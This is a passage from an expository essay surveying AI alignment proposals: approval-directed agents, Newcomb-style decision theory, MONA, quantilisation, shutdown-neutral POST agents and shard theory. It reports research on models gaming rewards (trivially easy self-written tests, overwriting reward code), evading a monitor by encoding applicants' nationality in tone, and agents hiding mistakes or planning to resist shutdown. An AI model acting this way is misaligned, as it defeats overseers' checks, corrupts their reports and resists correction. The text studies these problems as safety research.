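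Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), thinks these methods wouldn't work very well. He describes two difficulties, both from a 2018 essay by Abram Demski. A useful AI might have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so a learned imitation of the overseer would have to evaluate them, and its evaluations may differ from hers. The imitation would also be limited by her knowledge. An AI working on new kinds of nanotechnology might frame a plan in terms of a concept she has never encountered, and neither she nor the imitation could tell whether the plan was worth trying.

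The second difficulty is about usefulness, and giving the overseer more time to reflect would only partly solve it. Someone could explain the concept to her, but the explanation would have to be accurate and she would have to be able to check it. Christiano's claim that she needs to know what the system knows is therefore more demanding than it sounds when the system knows a great deal.

### What the designer can leave open

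Christiano's first argument for the action rule is that a designer can leave philosophical questions to the overseer. These include which decision theory to use, how to represent values as numbers, and which *prior* to use, meaning the probabilities a system starts with before it sees any evidence. Researchers still disagree about all three. If the designer of an outcome-maximising system chooses badly, the system may have no reason to correct her choice, and it might even make sure that future systems share its prior.

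Suppose, for example, that someone offers a system an enormous benefit, with almost no chance of delivering it, in return for all the company's money. If the benefit is large enough, a system with an unbounded utility function will pay. An approval-directed agent won't pay if it predicts that the overseer would think this absurd, even if nobody has worked out where the argument goes wrong. It also doesn't need a theory of its own place in the world to avoid damaging its own memory, because the overseer would rate that poorly.

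Christiano accepts that the agent might still need to answer one of these questions to decide what to do. He thinks a provisional answer will often be enough, because the overseer can reject an action that rests on a bad answer and can approve of replacing that answer. She can also approve changes to any other part of the agent's design, including its reasoning and the choice of who oversees it. The agent remains approval-directed only if she wants it to, so its reflective stability, or lack of it, depends on her. He regards this as an advantage, since her values may stay the same while she learns more.

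This argument is persuasive for mistakes that show up in particular actions, but less so for mistakes the overseer shares. If she has a bad prior and reflection doesn't correct it, an agent that predicts her judgements will act on the same prior.

### A test with Newcomb's problem

In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) examined whether a designer can leave decision theory to the overseer. He used Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a second one holding $1,000. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already filled the boxes. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

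*Evidential decision theory* treats a choice as evidence about the world. Taking only the opaque box is a sign that it is full, so that choice is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both boxes is a sign that the opaque box is empty, so that choice is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the choice causes. The agent can't change what is already in the opaque box, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

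In Oesterheld's model, the agent chooses the action it expects the overseer to reward most, and the overseer sets the reward by estimating how much utility resulted. Each of them may use either causal or evidential decision theory. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent got. Her estimate then depends only on the money, so her decision theory makes no difference. The choice depends on the agent's decision theory, so an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both.

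In the other version, the money goes into an investment that the overseer can't see, and she knows only which boxes the agent took. If she uses evidential decision theory, she gives a reward of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even an agent that uses causal decision theory will then take one box, because its choice causes the reward. If she instead uses causal decision theory and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, she gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, and either kind of agent takes both.

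| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | She sees the money | She sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Causal | Evidential | Both boxes | One box |
| Evidential | Causal | One box | Both boxes |
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |

Oesterheld proves the general result for the two theories. It holds even if the overseer has information that the agent lacks, because the agent can't expect evidence it hasn't seen to move an estimate in any particular direction. But he considers only a single choice by an agent that already understands its situation. He also covers only the two extreme cases, whereas real overseers often look at both the action and some of its results. The designer of such a system would have to get both theories right.

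So Christiano's claim holds if the overseer rates the action before she learns its results, a condition that Oesterheld thinks Christiano regards as essential. However, her ratings will then be less accurate, and the agent may learn more slowly. (MONA, a later training method, involves a similar trade-off for other reasons.) If a designer instead rewards an agent for observed results, the agent's own decision theory will determine its choices, so the designer can't leave decision theory to the overseer.

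Even when the condition holds, an overseer who believes in causal decision theory will agree, once the agent has taken both boxes, that it probably got only $1,000. If she sets rewards by that estimate, the agent will learn to take one box, which she considers irrational. To teach it to take both, she has to use an estimate that she thinks is inaccurate. The overseer therefore still has to commit to a decision theory whenever such a case comes up, even though the designer has avoided doing so.

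### Shutdown and small errors

An agent might receive a firm instruction to turn itself off but believe it could serve its users better by continuing to run. If it maximises its estimate of their welfare, it has a reason to ignore the instruction. An approval-directed agent estimates how its overseer would rate each option, and it shuts down if she would rate that higher than continuing to run. She might make exceptions for emergencies, but those would depend on how good the agent's information actually was.

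Christiano discusses an example from Yudkowsky in which an AI considers taking apart its user's brain to learn everything it can about what the user wants. This might be an efficient way to reduce uncertainty about the user's utility function, but an agent needs very little understanding of people to predict that the user wouldn't approve.

He doesn't think this fully explains how a machine should doubt itself. A full explanation would show how a reasoner can recognise that its own reasoning may be flawed and act more carefully as a result. The approval-directed agent acts carefully because the overseer wants it to, which leaves that reasoning to her. That may be enough for a designer who mainly wants the machine to stop when told.

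Christiano also expects mistakes in V to do less damage than mistakes in a utility function. If an apathetic overseer rates actions after only a superficial look, the agent will do mediocre work, and people will probably notice and fix the problem unless she has approved actions that conceal it. But a capable agent with a slightly wrong utility function has a reason to hide the mistake, since its users would otherwise change the function. Similarly, if an approval-directed agent turns out to be smarter than anyone expected, much of its intelligence may go unused.

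A related argument concerns deception. An agent that seeks a high rating in the future can gain by brainwashing the person who will give it. But if the overseer judges that plan as she is now, she gives it a low score. Byrnes thinks human pride works like this. Someone who admires an honest friend would love to have that friend's approval, but dislikes the idea of winning it by a trick as soon as he thinks of it, because he imagines what the friend would think of the trick. The comparison suggests that an intelligent mind can have this kind of motive, but it doesn't show that the motive is reliable, since people also deceive those they admire. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe design.

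### Learning from real judgements

The most practical advantage is that people can give some of the ratings. A person can spend an afternoon deciding whether an action was sensible, perhaps with AI assistants to explain it, whereas nobody can spend a million years deciding which future is best. Those judgements can then serve as labelled examples for *supervised learning*, which trains a system to reproduce the labels it is given. Christiano says this turns a very speculative scheme into something engineers could build today.

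His example is a program that had to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. The simple rule he wrote for making this choice performed poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label. The program would then follow the prediction, or ask him when the model was unsure.

An overseer's judgement after a few hours of reflection is also easier to predict, and less likely to be bizarre, than her judgement after an extremely long time. Someone who thinks for that long may come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that she is living in a simulation. But a few hours, or even a week, may not be enough for her to understand what a capable system is proposing. There is also far more data about cause and effect than about what people approve of. And an agent might find actions that distort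 the overseer's judgement when she merely looks at them.

A designer still has to specify who the overseer is and what counts as reflection. Christiano thinks these problems are just as serious for a system that maximises utility over outcomes. They may even be easier to solve for a system that chooses the action an overseer would rate highest. Researchers could try to infer from people's behaviour how they want an AI to act, which would require less guesswork about their ideal selves than inferring their preferences over whole worlds.

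### Act-based agents

Approval-directed agents belong to a wider family that Christiano calls *act-based agents*, a name he credits to Yudkowsky. In an Arbital post, he also includes imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. If a user needs a flight, an imitation learner books the one they would have told it to book. A narrow value learner might work out that the user wants to be home by Friday and find a route they would never have considered.

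These agents all serve the user's short-term preferences, but those preferences can still be well considered, just as a chess player can think for an hour about the next move.

Christiano argues that a wide range of interpretations of what a user wants are good enough for an agent to start from. An agent with any of these interpretations will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating him, and his answers will gradually bring it closer to the right interpretation. The designer only has to get the agent's initial interpretation within that range.

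Yudkowsky doubted this because he thought a system that predicts human choices might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, under a notion of utility that differs from theirs. It might then conclude that they would approve of an action that kills them. Christiano thought this would be a comically bad prediction of what a person would say. For him, the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain.

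Ryan Carey, commenting on the same post, raised a different problem. He thought that if an agent samples from actions people ordinarily take, actions near the good ones may well be good too, but that an agent searching for the highest-scoring action may find a strange one the designer never foresaw. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky doesn't address this. A model of the user could be right about killing and almost everything else, and still badly overrate some unfamiliar action. The very low score it gives to killing is therefore better protection when an agent considers a few ordinary options than when it searches through billions.

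All act-based agents also share the limit on foresight, so their users have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their machines. Christiano thought this was realistic if "peer" meant reasonably close in ability. A person could take several days to evaluate a decision that an AI made in seconds, or leave the evaluation to experts he trusted. Christiano intended the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was then, by which time he expected people to have better ideas about AI.

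### Christiano's later views

In his early posts, Christiano was cautiously optimistic that an approval-directed agent could be about as useful as a goal-directed one, even without an extremely powerful overseer. He later led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and helped introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback. Like his proposal, that method uses people's judgements instead of a goal written down by a designer. But training pushes the model to maximise a reward based on those judgements, and the people giving them have much less time and help than his hypothetical overseer.

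He now sounds much more worried. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gives "the continued difficulty of alignment" as one reason to think people could soon lose control of AI permanently. He also says the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. According to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*, he worries that reinforcement learning encourages models to maximise rewards, which could motivate them to seek power and hide what they are doing.

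Paul Christiano's view of better ratings has also become more qualified. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better graders will help with the next few generations of models (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

The doubt applies directly to the overseer who was supposed to become more capable along with her agent. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his prediction that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. His early posts also relied on this kind of AI help. But in a Toronto lecture covered by Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, he said that nobody has yet shown that weaker models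 can effectively supervise stronger ones.

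## Other methods that score actions or policies

Christiano now fears that overseers can't keep up with capable systems. One response is to train a system so that it gains nothing from plans its overseer wouldn't understand, even if she could never catch it carrying them out. Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a training method on this idea. Other proposals have a system copy people, limit how hard it optimises, or change what it can prefer, and several of them keep much of expected utility maximisation.

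### MONA

Reward hacking happens when an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-step hacks from multi-step hacks, in which an early step sets up a later one. Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect, partly because an early step can undermine the checks on later ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks because it trains each action on all the reward that follows. If r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, the target for the action at step t is

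r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's forecast:

r(t) + A(t)

A(t) is her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, which she must make without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if she can see why each step is worth taking. This is close to training an approval-directed agent, and Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's proposal as having a similar aim.

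In Camera Dropbox, the simplest of their three tests, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. It gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in.

Suppose the honest route takes four moves and the hack takes twelve. Without discounting, the total rewards are 0.96 and 1.88, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the hack. Suppose also that finishing honestly would take three more moves after a first step towards the hole, but five more after a first step towards the camera. The overseer forecasts further rewards of 0.97 and 0.95. After the 0.01 penalty for the first step itself, the two steps score 0.96 and 0.94 under MONA. The agent heads for the hole, because the forecast leaves out the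 reward for the second box.

In the experiment, agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera, while the agent trained with MONA didn't. Farquhar and colleagues also added errors to the forecast. With a poor forecast, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors there was some horizon at which it did well without blocking the camera.

The other two tests used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks with two steps. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It got a high reward, but its code did badly on better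 tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA got a lower reward and wrote better code. The researchers ran each method ten times and used the same rewards for both, so the difference came from whether the reward for the code influenced how the model wrote the tests. They had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave it room to improve, which they think subtly affected what it learned.

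In the last test, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, but cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to evade the monitor by conveying nationality through the tone of its summary. It favourably described the finances of a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but warned of "very little disposable income" for an English applicant with the same figures.

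This model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The model trained with MONA got about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score. Both models almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalties. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same, probably because the model was already reluctant to mention it. The penalty therefore had little effect on the results of this test.

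MONA's protection depends on how the overseer makes her forecast. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers replaced her forecast with the outcome when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The hack came back because the model being trained learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the fixed copy. MONA therefore needs the rating to be given before the outcome is known, as Oesterheld's result also does. If the overseer only reports the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

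Even when the forecast is good, the agent has an incentive to influence it, for example by making a bad action sound sensible. The agent can also still learn single-step hacks, such as writing code that looks up the expected answers to its own tests. MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a brilliant move that expert Go players first took for a mistake. In early 2025, they thought MONA's benefits didn't justify this drawback for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring instead.

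Their Camera Dropbox test used an exact forecast, which no real overseer could supply. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried a learned forecast instead. He trained two simple models to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to a hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

| Training in Camera Dropbox | Hacks | Does the task as intended |
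|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an exact forecast | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the figures in the first two rows from data that the DeepMind group had released, so they confirm its published result but don't come from a new training run. The last row is hard to interpret because he trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. We can't yet tell from his result whether an imperfect overseer makes MONA unsafe or only less useful.

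### Copying a trusted policy

An imitation learner scores an action by how likely a trusted person or program would be to take it. It is trained to match examples of that behaviour as closely as possible, so consequences matter only to the extent that the demonstrator considered them. Language models are first trained this way, since learning to predict human text is a kind of imitation.

An agent that perfectly imitates a person does no better than that person. Suppose a support worker settles 60% of similar complaints with a refund and 40% with a replacement, which are worth 5 and 7 on average. A copy of the worker averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8 per complaint, while an agent that always picks the option with the better forecast averages 7. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the overseer's forecast is the return that an expert would go on to get, a perfectly trained MONA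 agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation.

That result assumes the forecast is right. If replacements are really worth 3 but the forecast is higher, the MONA agent gets 3 every time, while the copy still gets 4.2. The copy doesn't choose options by their forecasts, so an error in the forecast can't affect its choices.

### Picking at random from the best actions

Carey worried that an agent searching for the highest-scoring action might find a strange one that nobody foresaw. *Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits that search. The system ranks the actions a trusted policy might take by their estimated utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how likely the trusted policy was to take each one. With *q* = 1 the system imitates the trusted policy, and as *q* approaches zero it comes to maximise estimated utility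 over the actions that policy might take.

Quantilisation comes with a guarantee about harm. Let p(*a*) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action *a*. The actions in the best fraction have a total probability of *q*, so the quantiliser takes each of them with probability p(*a*)/*q* and never takes the others. (If the cut-off falls in the middle of an action's probability, only part of that probability counts.) No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If c(*a*) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

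expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ Σ [p(*a*)/*q*]·c(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected harm from the trusted policy

The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. Suppose the trusted policy is equally likely to take any of 10,000 actions, one of which causes 1 unit of harm. The policy's expected harm is 0.0001. With *q* = 0.01, the quantiliser picks at random from the 100 actions that look best. If the harmful action is among them, the quantiliser takes it 1% of the time, so its expected harm is at most 0.01. A maximiser would take the harmful action every time if it ranked first.

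The system also takes a brilliant action that ranks first only 1% of the time. A designer can lower *q* to get better performance, but this weakens the guarantee. At *q* = 0.0001, the bound in this example is 1, so it gives no protection.

The guarantee also weakens if the system quantilises one step at a time. After two steps with *q* = 0.01, a particular pair of actions can be 10,000 times as likely as under the trusted policy. For a long task, it would be better for the system to rank whole plans and quantilise once, though finding enough complete plans from the trusted policy may take a lot of resources.

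Farquhar and colleagues object that it is hard to choose *q* and the right trusted policy. They also discuss a more common method, in which developers penalise a model for behaving too differently from how it did before reinforcement learning. The size of that change is not directly related to how dangerous an action is. Quantilisation does better here because it bounds harm, but the bound is useful only if the trusted policy does very little harm to begin with.

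### Rules inside a utility function

A designer can also put restrictions into the utility function itself. Suppose a trading firm has a program, A, that makes whichever trade has the highest expected profit, legal or not. The firm could build a second program with a utility function over actions. This function assigns a utility of 1 to copying the trade A would make if that trade is legal, or to making no trade if it is illegal. Every other action has a utility of 0.

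The second program maximises utility without valuing profit, and as long as A keeps to the law it makes the same trades.

This can go wrong because A plans ahead. A might buy shares for three days, intending to push up the price on the fourth with sham trades. The second program would copy the purchases, reject the sham trades, and end up with shares it had no other reason to buy. Preventing this requires a utility function that covers whole trajectories. Some rules need one anyway. For example, a rule against being the first to cheat a trading partner depends on earlier events, which the present state of the market may not show.

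It is also harder to train a program to follow rules than to make a profit, because a firm knows its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. One solution is to train A first, and then train the second program to imitate A with the illegal trades filtered out. This takes roughly two training runs instead of one. It would also be dangerous if A were capable enough to do serious harm before the second program was trained.

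### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

An agent that wants more of almost anything can usually get more by avoiding shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes to prevent this by changing which outcomes the agent compares. Under POST ("preferences only between same-length trajectories"), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories with the same length, meaning the same time until shutdown, but none between trajectories with different lengths.

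Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This is different from ordinary indifference. Someone who likes chocolate and is indifferent between mint and pistachio ice cream will choose mint once it has chocolate chips in it. A POST-agent's preferences are incomplete because it keeps choosing at random between a short trajectory and a long one, however much better either becomes.

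Real choices are rarely between two fixed lengths, because an agent can usually affect only the chances of an early or late shutdown. Thornley derives *neutrality* from POST and some conditions he expects any competent agent to meet. A neutral agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. The main step is that an agent won't sacrifice anything to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between. For example, if you have no preference between the flavours on a wheel, you won't bribe the ice-cream seller to rig the spin.

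In his example, a badly trained agent's only goal is paperclips. Resisting shutdown leaves it with one fewer paperclip now but makes an early shutdown much less likely.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip in both cases. Thornley argues that a neutral agent would allow shutdown in nearly every case, since resisting almost always uses time or resources that it could have spent on its goal. There are exceptions, such as an agent that happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button, so he recommends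 having several independent ways to switch the agent off.

Neutrality alone doesn't determine what the agent does when one option is better for short trajectories and another for long ones. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule called Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent works out an option's expected utility for each possible length and adds up the results without weighting them by how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or make an investment that pays $3 later if it is still running. If the two lengths count equally, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. The agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it is shut down, although its actual beliefs about this can be accurate.

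The main objection to the proposal is that such an agent can be reckless. Thornley imagines an agent that can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it steals, it has a 99% chance of being shut down at once, compared with 1% if it earns the money honestly. If it isn't shut down, it earns another $100 either way. Honest work brings in about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but for any given length of time the agent runs, stealing brings in $1 more, so the neutral agent steals.

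He replies that people can then shut the agent down and train it to care about the law. This is reasonable when the damage is small. But the prospect of shutdown doesn't deter an agent of this kind, so the reply doesn't help with serious harm it can do before anyone reacts.

Thornley and colleagues have tested a way of training simple agents to satisfy POST. They lower the reward when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices, so that its best strategy is to choose the length at random. Thornley says the method works well in that setting. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects more broadly that technical solutions to shutdown resistance reduce performance considerably. He thinks researchers need to learn more about the causes and extent of the resistance to judge whether the loss of performance is justified.

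### Choosing a whole policy in advance

An agent that follows the policy rule can choose its whole plan before it observes anything and then keep to it. Decision theorists call this kind of choice *updateless*, because the agent still judges the plan by the probabilities it started with.

In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. An agent that chooses act by act sees that paying loses $100 and gains nothing, so it refuses. An updateless agent compares the two policies from before the toss:

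Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

The agent pays. It is still maximising expected utility over outcomes, but with the odds from before the toss, so it has to accept a sure loss when the coin lands tails. It also depends heavily on its starting probabilities, because it never revises the odds it uses to judge the plan.

People can sometimes exploit an agent with incomplete preferences, such as a POST-agent, through a series of trades. Thornley suggests that the agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it, but this creates a difficulty, because he also describes a case in which a neutral agent benefits from planning to resist shutdown.

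In that case, the agent earns $2 and learns the result of a coin toss. After bad news, it will earn nothing more and be shut down late. After good news, it will earn $3 more if it avoids an early shutdown. Its chance of avoiding one is 20%, or 80% if it resists. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist on its behalf after good news. This raises its expected earnings given a late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33, because a late shutdown is then more likely to come with the extra $3. Its earnings given an early shutdown stay at $2. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if the robot is free.

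Thornley thinks such cases will rarely cause trouble, because building the robot will take resources, and the way that uses the fewest will probably be easy for people to notice. He also points out that an agent that can't bind itself in advance won't resist after the toss, because resisting then would leave it worse off whatever the length.

But an agent that reliably sticks to its plans doesn't need a robot. Suppose resisting costs it 10 cents. A plan to resist after good news scores $1.90 for an early shutdown and about $3.29 for a late one, a total of $5.19. A plan never to resist scores $2 and $2.50, a total of $4.50. If the two lengths count equally, an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance will plan to resist and then do so. A designer would need to train the agent to keep the plans that protect it from exploitation without also making it keep the plan to resist.

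### Norms for a role

In his case for POST, Thornley credits *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* with a more general use for incomplete preferences. A designer could give a system preferences between options within each context but not across contexts. For example, an assistant might rank the ways of helping one user without ranking that user's interests against another's.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further in its main proposal, which is to align a system with norms suited to its social role instead of with preferences. An assistant would follow standards for assistants that the people it affects could agree on. The trading program might have to carry out its clients' orders before its own and tell clients about conflicts of interest, as a human broker would. These norms apply to the system's conduct and don't require it to maximise anything, so several actions may be acceptable,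 and the client can choose among them.

A system like this lacks the single ranking that expected utility provides. If a client's order would help to manipulate the market, the broker's duty to the client conflicts with its duty to everyone else, and a list of norms may not settle which comes first. People can often work this out by asking what the role is for. A machine would have to do the same, or ask someone who can. The people affected would also first have to agree on the norms.

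## The case that capable systems are collections of heuristics

Every proposal so far starts with a rule that a designer wants a system to follow, but developers train large neural networks rather than writing such a rule into them. Training may leave a network with many useful habits and no overall aim. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, developed a well-known version of this view called *shard theory*. It began as an account of how people come to value things. It applies to AI because, according to AXRP's (2023) introduction to an interview with Pope, it focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

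### From rewards to drives

When something triggers the brain's reward system, a process called *credit assignment* strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The reward strengthens whatever came before it, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. After enough such events, the person develops a lasting drive towards friendship that influences decisions only in some situations. Pope and Turner call such a drive a *shard*.

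A shard can start as little more than a reflex. In one of their examples, a baby has learned to grab and drink any juice in front of her. One day she happens to turn round, sees juice behind her and drinks it. The reward strengthens turning round as well as drinking, but mainly in situations where she believes there is juice behind her. Through many such steps, her reflexes become connected to her picture of the world, and she begins to make crude plans for getting juice.

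Other rewards give her other shards, such as one for being near friendly adults. Her behaviour depends on all the shards active at the time. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding. The juice shard makes her more likely to choose plans that lead to juice, and other shards may make her more or less likely to choose the same plans.

The file-tidying system could develop in a similar way. Suppose it earned reward mostly for freeing space during nightly clean-ups, and mostly for protecting files while answering employees' questions. It might end up with two drives whose strength depends on the task.

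| Task | Push towards deleting | Push towards keeping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly clean-up | 3 | 1 | Deletes the file |
| Answering an employee | 1 | 3 | Keeps the file |

The file, the free space and the risk can be identical in both rows, so no fixed trade-off between free space and lost files explains both results. Someone could write a utility function that also depends on the task, but only after looking at what the system does. The system is also wasteful, because at night it will delete some files more valuable than files it keeps during the day. A defender of expected utility would expect further training to correct this.

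### Reward is not the optimisation target

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained with reward won't necessarily come to want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

His argument depends on how the reward enters the learning algorithm. In REINFORCE, one of the algorithms he has in mind, the basic update after an action is

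change in the network's weights = α · R · ∇log π(*a*|*s*)

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, R is the reward that followed, and α sets the step size. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes the action more likely, so the reward only determines how far the weights move in that direction.

For example, suppose a robot is equally likely to pick up a piece of trash or ignore it, and its policy has one adjustable number for each action. If it picks up the trash and gets a reward of 1, with α = 0.1, the probability that it picks up trash next time rises to about 52.5%. Nothing in this update requires the robot to think about reward.

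Now suppose a person gives the reward by pressing a button, and the robot eventually works this out. The robot could then press the button itself, but Turner thinks it would have little reason to, because its past rewards strengthened thoughts about trash. Pressing the button would only make it more likely to press the button again. Pope adds that the robot might still want to control the button to stop anyone from changing its values, but it would then be seeking power rather than reward.

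Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying everything often enough. Turner says that if people met those conditions, they would cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug they had never tried.

He also answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it didn't produce people whose main aim is to do that. Training also selects for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one it ever sees, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

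One of Turner's arguments fits less well with the idea of a collection of heuristics. He says an intelligent agent that cares about putting away trash would avoid the button because pressing it could make the agent stop caring about trash. This is Omohundro's argument about agents protecting their goals, and it assumes the agent can foresee a change in its values and act to prevent it. Even if Turner is right about reward, that rules out only one easy argument for a single maximised quantity. A trained system could still maximise something else, such as the number of clean rooms.

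His conclusion also depends on the type of algorithm. He has since said the essay is about "model-free" methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world to plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that gwern, a pseudonymous writer, thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Reward is clearly the target for a program that searches through plans for the one with the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts this about AIXI, but doubts AIXI resembles any system that real training would produce.

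In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdraws an earlier argument that an agent would learn about reward too late for reward to become its main goal. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it by itself.

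He distinguishes reward optimisation from *specification gaming*, the familiar kind of reward hacking, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into code. A reward optimiser might instead overwrite the program that calculates its reward. In an Anthropic experiment he cites, the model did this in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

One person who replied to the essay thought that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, does in some weak sense "want" to "solve the task", and will try strange new methods that training never rewarded. This is harder to explain on the heuristics view than a few cases of tampering, because a habit formed by past rewards doesn't obviously lead to a new method. But the same person thought this drive was only one of several in the model, and probably active only in certain kinds of coding.

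### Strong coherence

DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment, has made a more general case against expecting a single goal. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod defines a system with *strong coherence* as one whose decisions are well described, at least approximately, by the rule

choose the action *a* with the largest E[U(*s*)]

where *s* is the resulting state of the world and U is a single function that never changes. The restriction to states rules out trivial descriptions, such as a utility function over whole histories that gives 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. DragonGod also sets aside committees of subagents that each have their own utility function.

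DragonGod's main evidence comes from people and other mammals. Fear, play, friendship and love probably helped their ancestors to survive and have offspring, but people and animals now seem to value these things for their own sake. Evolution selected for one quantity and produced a mixture of drives. This supports the heuristics view better than the argument about reward does, because it suggests that selection produced several goals, not just one goal that differed from its target.

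DragonGod's *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* (2023) extends the claim from reinforcement learning to any process that builds intelligent systems by gradual improvement, including evolution and the usual methods of training neural networks. DragonGod expects all such processes to produce systems that carry out whatever computations were associated with good performance in the past. DragonGod believes that learning is the only way to build capable systems for the real world, and doubts that people could write a program by hand that recognises images as well as AlexNet, a 2012 neural network.

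Christiano's suspicion that good reasoning is messy also rests partly on the success of systems that learn. However, a complicated mechanism can do something simple. A network might use millions of weights to add two numbers, and we could still predict its output by adding the numbers ourselves. So messy reasoning makes it harder to find a single goal inside a system, but the system could still have one.

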